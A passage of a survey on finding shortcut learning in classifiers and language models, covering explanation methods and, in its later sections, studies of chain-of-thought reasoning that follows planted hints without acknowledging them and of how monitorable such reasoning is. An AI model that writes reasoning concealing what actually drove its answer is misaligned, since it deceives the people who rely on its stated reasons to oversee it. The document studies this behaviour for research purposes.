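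Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT and the ordered pair, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from the masking token to the padding token cut precision from 0.71 to 0.14. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its L2 norm reduced BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the tests. Judging a result therefore requires knowing the settings a developer used, as well as whether the method was "gradients" or "Integrated Gradients".

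Each figure comes from a single training run, and Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. The planted rules were perfectly reliable, which real shortcuts seldom are. Anyone who sees "zeroa" at the top of a ranking will know that something is wrong, but a developer who sees "the" there may well blame the explanation method and investigate no further.

### Cues the developer does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the developer doesn't know about the shortcut. Their models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, or identified dog breeds. The planted signal was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, always linked to one class. They tested three kinds of explanation:

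- Importance maps, made with four gradient-based methods.
- Concept activation, in which the developer collects pictures that share some concept, such as a hospital tag. The method finds the direction in the network's internal vectors that separates these pictures from others, then measures how strongly the prediction responds to a change in that direction.
- Training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training example influenced a particular prediction.

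The maps were scored for image similarity, on a scale where unrelated pictures get close to 0 and identical ones get 1. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the maps of models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21.

Importance maps can give false alarms on normal models, which hardly use the tag. On tagged X-rays of hands, these models' maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag. With plain gradients on dog breeds, normal models scored higher (0.76) than models that relied on the tag (0.71).

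A developer who doesn't suspect the tag will probably look at maps of ordinary pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that normal and shortcut models produced for such pictures, and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning of the shortcut. Their results only partly support this. For bone age, three of the four methods gave similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and wouldn't know from an odd-looking map of a hand that the problem is a tag in other pictures.

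Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, the shortcut models' results looked like those of normal models. Training-point ranking also depended on what was tested. Tagged pictures made up more of the most influential training examples only when someone chose a test picture with a tag.

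In the user study described in the first section, participants rated whether they would recommend the dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings with and without a warning about possible spurious signals.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
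| Importance maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw any of the explanations gave the shortcut model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The explanations made people warier, but a 3 is neutral, and a developer who felt that way might well release the model. Training-point ranking made people just as wary of the normal model. Among people who had been warned, only concept activation helped, with a median of 2 for the shortcut model.

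These results are compatible with the near-perfect precision that Bastings and colleagues found for one method on BERT. They explained only texts that contained the planted tokens and checked the rankings against a list of those tokens. A developer without such a list has to come across an input that contains the cue, generate an explanation for the class linked to that cue, and recognize that the highlighted part shouldn't matter.

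When a cue is rare, even the first step, seeing it in an explanation, is unlikely. In the earlier experiment with planted actors' names, GPT-2 learned the shortcut when 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. Someone who reads the explanations of 50 random reviews from that set has about a 14% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance. A developer who already suspects a particular name can search for it and check a few of the reviews that contain it.

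### What made the horse tag visible

Researchers did find a cue that nobody had suspected in the source tag on the horse photographs. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone unnoticed in the dataset for almost a decade. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a neural network. They explained its predictions with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the model's output backwards one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

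Several circumstances helped the researchers spot the shortcut. The tag was in a corner, well away from the horse, so the highlighting fell on something clearly unrelated to horses. The tag also appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures, so ten random ones have an 89% chance of including at least one with a tag. The researchers could also compare the older model with a neural network whose maps highlighted the horse and rider. The two models recognised horses almost equally well (80.5% and 81.6% average precision), so the maps were the first sign of a difference. Cutting out the tag confirmed it, because the network's output hardly changed while the older model's confidence dropped.

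The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. SpRAy separated four strategies in the older model's maps for horse pictures: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

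SpRAy revealed that the network had a strategy for aeroplane pictures based on the image border. The researchers' software had padded the pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

With SpRAy, a person still has to work out what each group of maps means, but there are only a few groups instead of thousands of separate maps. The method relies on the highlights falling in similar places, as they do for a tag in a corner. An exclamation mark or a stop word can appear anywhere in a review, so a version for text would probably have to combine each word's scores across many reviews. Filippova and Ebert suggested combining scores in this way but did not test it.

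### Proposing patterns and editing them out

Some shortcuts rely on overall properties of the input rather than on particular words. A natural language inference model may predict entailment because the two sentences share many words, or neutral because the hypothesis is long. Highlighting can show the shared words, but a reader would have to guess that the model is relying on how many there are.

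Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, avoid importance scores altogether. Their method has a language model propose possible shortcuts, then tests whether a classifier depends on them. On MultiNLI, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word".
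2. The pipeline repairs or discards faulty code and merges duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. It keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the sample and again in another part, then selects the ten best.
4. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier still predicts that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed.
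5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.
6. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pipeline concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

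By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability, BERT | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
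| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

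Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model can ignore a pattern strongly linked to the label. But that pattern caused a larger drop in BERT's probability than one of the confirmed patterns did, and it may have failed the test for lack of examples, since it occurs in only 1% of contradictions. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, because three patterns that BERT relied on changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than three points.

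The editing step helps separate a model's legitimate use of "not" from the excess reliance described earlier. If an edit removes the negation and the pair is still a contradiction, a model that understands the sentences should remain about as confident. However, not every edit keeps the correct label. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 did. An edit can also change other properties of the text, and the pipeline often removes several patterns at once, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

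Rediscovering negation and word overlap in MultiNLI is also a fairly easy test, since researchers have written about both for years and the language model may have been trained on their papers. CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled by toxicity, was a harder test. Without seeing the demographic annotations, the pipeline found patterns containing terms for six of the eight annotated groups. BERT and RoBERTa both relied on all ten patterns the pipeline selected, at least when the edits removed several together.

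On CivilComments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern looks more like a core feature than a spurious one.

On film reviews, the pipeline selected opinion words such as "stupid" and "brilliant" and detected no reliance by BERT on any of those it could test (five on SST and eight on IMDB). BERT surely does use opinion words, but the edits had to preserve each review's verdict, so they presumably replaced "stupid" with another negative expression, which BERT also classified as negative. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result and present it as a sign that the test works.

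The pipeline favours patterns that are strong individually, so it can miss weak ones that help in combination. All ten patterns it selected for the IMDB film reviews were opinion words, although stop words also help to predict the labels, each by a small amount. The pipeline also can't find shortcuts based on topic or style unless the language model can express them as a line of code.

The patterns it does find are useful for retraining models. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using the nine patterns it relied on in MultiNLI. Accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading, rose from about 52% to 65% with the best of several training methods. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

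### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

Another approach is to look for the parts of a network that carry the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues, who traced the planted actors' names through GPT-2, turned their findings into a scoring method called *head-based token attribution*. It first selects the attention heads whose output pushes the prediction strongly towards one label. For each word, it then calculates

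score = Σ attention weight × push towards a label

where the sum covers the selected heads, and the push is what the word's vector would contribute if the head gave it full attention. A word with a large attention weight but no information about the label gets a score near zero, which an ordinary display of attention weights would not show.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether importance scores could distinguish a planted name from a random name in the same review. Their method and LIME did this about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. Their method left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000.

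Switching off the selected heads showed that the model depended on them. The wrong actor's name had reduced accuracy by 30 points on average, but with the heads off it reduced accuracy by only 6. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 81.4% on positive reviews containing the "negative" name, and from 31.6% to 61.8% on negative reviews containing the "positive" name. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the classifier seems to have needed these heads for little besides the shortcut.

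The names don't have to be specified in advance, because the method selects heads by their effect on the label. On film reviews without planted names, it was better than LIME and Integrated Gradients at picking out the rating "4/10", a shortcut already in the data. But a developer still has to look at a review that contains the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that their method, like attention weights, could highlight a full stop only because the model stores its representation of the sentence there.

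*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested one kind of shortcut in one fairly small model. It found no earlier report of the internal circuit behind a shortcut in a transformer for medical images, although researchers had documented such shortcuts many times from models' behaviour.

Other researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite the activity of a layer as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses these features to remove a known shortcut. A classifier learns to predict people's profession from data in which profession is correlated with gender. The experimenters then switch off the features that represent gender and measure accuracy on balanced data. As with concept activation, they have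 to know which attribute to look for.

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut could browse the features instead. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for doing this with text classifiers. For each feature, such as one in a news-topic classifier that responds to sports statistics, the tool shows snippets that activate it and a table of the model's correct and incorrect predictions on those texts. If a feature represents a shortcut, the table should include the model's mistakes on the minority group, provided the developer's data contain enough examples from that group.

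## Language models whose written reasons leave out the shortcut

A developer can also ask a large language model for its reasons. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This text usually reads like a sensible argument, so it is unlikely to reveal a shortcut as obviously as a highlighted full stop would. The greater risk is that the model relies on a shortcut and gives a plausible reason that hides it.

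### One date in the fine-tuning data

Large pretrained models still learn shortcuts. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. They inserted one date at a random place in every training example of one class, then put a date in all 25,000 test reviews.

| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
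|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Fine-tuned with a date in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Fine-tuned with a date in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date was a perfect clue during training because it appeared in every example of one class and none of the other. But the models also learned to use the date when it appeared in only a quarter to a half of the examples. Neither larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, nor longer training solved the problem.

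The effect of LoRA's *rank*, which sets how many weights it adds, depended on how heavily the researchers had altered the data. With one date per text, a higher rank made the models rely more on the date. When inserted tokens made up a tenth of the text in half the examples, a higher rank generally made the models rely less on those tokens.

### Agents that search the web because of a label

A shortcut can also change the steps a model takes to reach its answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a language model that can call tools such as web search, and rewarded it for each correct final answer. The training set had 500 factual questions, where a search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. In one version, every factual question began with a source label containing "WEB_INDEX_742".

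The researchers then gave the agent school maths problems with and without the label. It searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the label and 0.9% of those without it. An agent trained without the label searched on 1.5% and 0.1%, respectively. The unnecessary searches barely affected accuracy (83.0% with the label and 84.4% without), so a test that checked only final answers would probably have missed the shortcut.

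The researchers also attached labels that suggested code to the maths problems in training, but these had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues think an agent forms such shortcuts only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways. The meaning of the label also mattered, because code labels on factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

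Penalising every tool call that another language model classified as unnecessary reduced the effect of the search labels to 0.3 points or less. This worked because the researchers could see the tool calls. When a shortcut affects only the answer, readers may be able to notice it only in the written reasoning.

### How often models acknowledge a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of models' written reasoning in 2023. In one version, the prompt contains several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct options all have the same letter. The examples act like a small training set in which the letter predicts the answer. Models chose that letter more often on new questions, but their reasoning did not mention the pattern.

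Later studies usually plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. They run the model with and without the hint, select the cases where it switches to the hinted answer, and count how many of its written reasons acknowledge the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results with acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Five of the hints added text to the prompt that attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, the question's metadata, an automated grading system, or a stolen answer key. These hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each text depended on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords, such as "professor", and passed the remaining texts to three other language models.

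| Model | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
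| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

Claude classified about 30% of the texts as not acknowledging the hint. The two methods disagreed most about the professor hint, which Claude counted as acknowledged in 53.9% of texts and the other method in 97.3%. This is probably because many texts mention the professor but present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A reader of such a text can tell that the model received the hint, but not that the hint changed the answer.

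DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed since the earlier test. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Some switches may also have happened by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so a model could have moved to the hinted option for unrelated reasons and would then have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which had the lowest acknowledgement rate (35.5%) but also the fewest switches (650).

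People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short final answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

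### Simple hints and hints that need calculation

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, allowed for chance in a test of 11 models. They used 60 questions per model, all of which the model could usually answer correctly. Their measure is

undisclosed hint-following = share of questions where the model follows the hint without acknowledging it − share where it picks that option with no hint

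With a simple hint, an answer placed in the question's metadata, scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. A low score can mean either that the model rarely followed the hint or that it usually acknowledged doing so. How often a model followed the hint did not predict how often it acknowledged it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but was about average at acknowledging it, while GPT-5.5 followed it moderately often and was the least likely to acknowledge it.

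Other hints required a calculation. For example, the model might have to add the positions of X and D in the alphabet, counting A as 0, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. That gives 23 + 3 = 26, with a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. For most models, the rate of following these hints without disclosing them fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but it almost always showed the calculation.

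Dhoot and colleagues conclude that people can monitor a model's reasoning more reliably when the behaviour they want to catch requires a lot of computation. This helps little with shortcuts, which are usually easy to use. A model can detect an exclamation mark or a repeated option letter without any written calculation, so these cues resemble the simple hints. The experiment also can't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode the hint or because it was less willing to follow it.

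The researchers also tested OLMo-3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After fine-tuning on example responses, it followed 19% of simple hints and failed to acknowledge 43% of those, after a correction for chance. Its written reasoning often reached the correct answer, mentioned the conflict with the metadata, and then openly switched to the hinted answer. After further training on pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints (15%) but left 57% of them unacknowledged. Its reasoning now tended to give a new derivation of the hinted answer and present it as the model's own. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following to 10%, with no significant change in the unacknowledged share. These results come from one family of models, but they show that the same stage of training can make a model less likely to follow a cue and more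 likely to leave the cue unacknowledged when it does.

### Influences that nobody planted as hints

Planted hints are convenient because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need them. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The reasoning for at least one answer must be wrong, and something other than the comparison probably influenced the model. The paper's own experiments also found reasoning that gave no false cause but left out important parts of the decision.

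An irrelevant detail can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and included the area of the laboratory floor in the question. The model correctly answered 36 joules each time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two-thirds when the stated floor area rose from 10 to 80 m².

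Mishra and colleagues wrote 155 such sets of problems and used algebra software to verify that the added detail could not change the answer. Their threshold for sensitivity to the detail was a drop in probability of about 40%. Of the 140 sets in the main analysis, Qwen was sensitive in half and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 22.9%.

Qwen's written reasoning predicted this sensitivity poorly. A classifier trained on its chains of thought scored 0.599 at separating sensitive sets from stable ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the network's internal vectors scored 0.760. But one that used only the model's uncertainty about its next word scored 0.727, so most of the useful information was available without looking inside the network.

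### A written step that the model can skip

In these experiments, it is hard to know which written steps a model used. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, made this easier to test by training small transformers on arithmetic. Each example has a problem, one written step and an answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is *modular*, meaning only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Here that number is 97, so −1 becomes 96. A model can write the same text whether it gets the answer from the written step, "18 − 19", or works it out directly from the problem and ignores the step.

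To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the model's answer changed. Their *interventional non-flip rate* (INR) is the share of test problems where the answer stayed the same. A rate near 0 means the model uses the written step, and a rate near 1 normally means it doesn't.

In one experiment, researchers corrupted 1% of the training problems and 10% of the written steps but left the final answers correct. Using the written step then gave the right answer about 90% of the time, compared with about 99% for working directly from the problem. The network first learned to use the step and later began skipping it. When the steps contained few enough errors, the network kept using them, even if skipping them would have been slightly more accurate. Gradient descent's preference for easy features helps keep the network using the written steps,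 because they are easier to use than the full problem.

To add a shortcut, Wang and colleagues changed the modulus to 38 and used problems of this form:

(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

Some values of c make the written step less necessary. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. Because 38 is 2 × 19, if c is 19, the answer is 0 when a − b is even and 19 when it is odd, so the model only needs to know whether a − b is even. The researchers also include c = 2 because they think it makes 0 a likely answer, but it gives 0 only about 5% of the time.

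A model that always answers 0 when c is 0 gets those problems right without doing the subtraction, even if its written step is wrong. It therefore doesn't need to learn to use the step for them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut made the models skip the step more often. They write that the INR was "lower" on shortcut problems, but their definition and other measures imply that it was higher.

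But even a model that always used the step would have a higher INR on these problems. When c is 0, changing d can't change the correct answer, so the model's INR would be 100%. It would be 50% when c is 19 and about 5% when c is 2. If the three values were equally common, the model would average about 52% on the shortcut problems and about 8% on all problems. So a gap between the two sets doesn't establish that the models skipped the step. An INR well above 52% on the shortcut problems would be better evidence.

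The same difficulty arises with hints. If the prompt contains the answer, a model can give the same answer even after an experimenter changes its reasoning, and the rest of the text may have contributed nothing to it.

### Does leaving out the hint make the whole text unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests can count a text as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A short text can't mention everything that affected the answer, and it may describe some of the model's reasoning correctly even if it omits the hint.

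They also asked the same question many times and, among runs where the model followed the hint, counted how often at least one of several texts acknowledged it. With the professor hint and 16 texts, this happened close to 90% of the time for Gemma-3-4B but less than 50% of the time for the other two small models. With less obvious hints, such as metadata, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

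Zaman and Srivastava think the rise shows that many of the texts that omitted the hint were merely incomplete. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its texts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who reads a single text would still have an 87% chance of not learning about the hint.

Their second argument is stronger. If a model settles on the hinted answer immediately and writes the reasoning afterwards, the text should have no effect on the answer. To test this, they combined prompts and texts from different runs and measured p, the probability the model gives to the hinted answer:

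direct effect = p(hint, original text) − p(no hint, original text)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, original text)

The original text comes from the run without the hint, and the new text from the run with it. Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new text, 0.40 with only the hint, and 0.50 with only the new text. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the new texts never acknowledged the hint. The texts were therefore not just justifications written after the decision.

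Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found something similar by measuring a model's confidence after each step of its reasoning. In some smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, written reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint often led the model towards the hinted answer. In QwQ-32B, confidence in the hinted answer was often high before the reasoning began and stayed high, even when the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Whether the reasoning faithfully reports the hint therefore doesn't reliably show how much it influenced the answer.

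Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make every sentence in an explanation false. But someone who reads that explanation will expect the model to give the same answer without the hint, and in these cases it doesn't. For finding shortcuts, the hint is the most important thing the explanation could have mentioned.

Their automatic judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it marked as acknowledging the hint did, and it identified only 31% of all the texts that acknowledged the hint. They repeated some of their other tests on texts that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

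### Are correct explanations harder to fake than correct labels?

Camburu (2020) argues in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that there is reason for optimism because spurious cues help a model produce correct labels more than correct explanations. The thesis introduces e-SNLI, which adds about 570,000 human-written explanations to the natural language inference dataset SNLI. In one example, the premise is that a woman is walking her dog in the park, and the hypothesis is that a person is in the park. The explanation is that a woman is a person, and that walking in the park implies being there.

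A model given only the hypothesis might predict "entailment" because general words like "person" are common in entailed sentences, but it would be very unlikely to guess that the premise mentions a woman walking. A correct explanation is therefore good evidence that a model has used more than the hypothesis.

The argument is weaker for a model that sees the whole input as well as the cue. It can choose the label from the cue and then use the rest of the input to write a correct explanation. The explanation shows that the model can justify the label, but not that it chose the label for that reason.

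*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases close to this. Its prompts included a tentative suggestion of the correct answer, and the researchers kept cases where the model answered incorrectly without the suggestion and correctly with it. They also removed the texts that referred to the suggestion, but there were only three. Models can evidently use a cue to reach the right answer and then write reasoning that doesn't mention it, and if that reasoning is also correct, readers can't detect the cue from the text.

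Camburu's argument is stronger when the cue points to a wrong answer, as in most of the hint experiments. No sound argument leads to a wrong answer, so the reasoning must contain a mistake or a gap that an expert could find. The further derivations that OLMo-3 wrote to support the hinted answer are an example. But a reader who can't solve the problem may not notice the mistake, and shortcuts usually give the right answer on in-distribution data, so the reasoning there may not contain one.

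Camburu does not assume that generated explanations are faithful, and also looks for contradictions between them. For example, a model might generate an explanation stating that there is a dog in an image and another stating that there is no dog in the same image. A contradiction like this means that either the explanations misreport how the model decides or the model decides in a flawed way, but it doesn't show which.

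### Training on written reasons

Training a model to write explanations might make it rely less on shortcuts if correct explanations require more than a shortcut. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this with six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned some to produce only labels and others to produce labels followed by explanations. The tasks were natural language inference, with explanations from e-SNLI, and commonsense question answering.

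They measured reliance on shortcuts with tests where the usual cues are misleading, such as HANS, and with ordinary test examples where the words point to the wrong label. The results depended on the model, the task and the amount of training data:

- On natural language inference, explanations helped BART and GPT-2 when there were few training examples. With more data, they made most of the models worse on the examples with misleading words.
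- Both T5 models did worse on HANS with any amount of data. But with at least 5,000 examples, the larger one had a smaller gap between examples with helpful and misleading words.
- On commonsense questions, explanations generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT-2. They tended to hurt the smaller versions and both T5 models when the researchers used all 7,598 training examples.

The content of the explanations also affected the results. Within each family, larger models benefited more, so these findings may not apply to today's much larger models.

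The results may be mixed partly because these models wrote the label first, so they could not use the explanation to choose it. Writing explanations could help only by changing what the models learned during training, and a model can learn to write good explanations while still choosing labels with a shortcut. A model that reasons before it answers can use what it has written, but the hint experiments show that the hint can still determine the answer.

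*CRoS* (2026) instead rewards a model during training when its written reasoning affects its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a number-sequence problem, seven models switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Most of them justified 0 without mentioning the hint. The model trained with CRoS acknowledged the hint but still used it and got the answer wrong.

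## Whether training against shortcuts gives better rationales

In the CRoS example, training improved the model's explanation but not its answer. Training against shortcuts can aim to change what a model relies on, what its explanation shows, or both. Uniform-margin losses and last-layer retraining are meant only to change what the model relies on. Researchers tested the diversity LSTM and attack-based training largely by checking whether the highlighting improved. A method that changes only the explanation can hide a shortcut the model still uses.

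### Training the explanation to match human highlights

*Explanation regularisation* uses texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label. Training minimises

loss = classification loss + λ × distance(importance scores, human highlights)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose a person has highlighted only "awful" in "Awful film!", and the model gives attention weights of 0.1 to "awful", 0.1 to "film" and 0.8 to the exclamation mark. The target weights are 1, 0 and 0, so the average absolute difference is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. Moving attention to "awful" reduces the loss, and researchers hope that the model will then rely on the word as well.

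Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether guiding a model's importance scores makes it rely more on the highlighted words. They guided one kind of score while training a RoBERTa-based classifier on SST, a set of film-review sentences, and then checked other kinds that the training had not guided. If the model does rely more on the highlighted words, those other scores should also rise for them.

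They guided either the attention weights in the top layer or *attention rollout*, which combines the weights from all layers. DecompX, one of the unguided methods, traces each word's contribution through the whole network. The first four columns of numbers show the chance, in per cent, that a random highlighted word scores higher than a random unhighlighted one. The last three show F1 scores for classification, averaged over 15 runs.

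| Guided score | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient × input | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, full film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Attention rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
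| Attention rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

Guiding top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the highlights and left the other three scores in the table almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the extra loss in the top layer while the lower layers worked as before. A transformer can do this easily because, by the top layer, the vector at "awful" can already contain information from the exclamation mark. Moving attention to "awful" therefore doesn't stop the model from using the punctuation.

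Attention rollout is harder to change in this way because it covers every layer. It hardly changed with ordinary training because the researchers chose λ for good classification. In the strict version, they required the explanation loss to stay close to its lowest achievable value. All the importance scores then shifted towards the highlighted words, but classification got worse on every dataset.

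The small gains on full film reviews and Yelp in the second row therefore need another explanation. Ferreira and colleagues found that guided training produced fewer runs that generalised badly. On the film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Runs that agreed more closely with the highlights did not tend to score better out of distribution.

These results come from one pretrained model and one task, and the highlights in SST come from a rule applied to people's ratings of phrases. The researchers measured reliance with importance scores, which can be wrong, and had no known shortcut to remove.

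### Random words as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a comparison that earlier studies left out. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to match either human highlights or the same number of random words, chosen from outside the highlights where possible. If highlights help because they point to the right evidence, training on random words should be useless or harmful.

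Guiding BERT's attention toward random words often improved its predictions about as much as guiding it toward words highlighted by humans. With 500 film reviews for training and no guidance, BERT had an average F1 of 0.74 on new reviews from the same source. The researchers then guided its attention using five different measures of the distance between attention and its target. BERT scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with human highlights, and between 0.80 and 0.92 with random words. On Yelp reviews, one of the five measures raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.80 with human highlights and to 0.78 with random words. When BERT trained on all 1,472 film reviews, it scored 0.79 on Yelp without guidance and 0.80 with either target.

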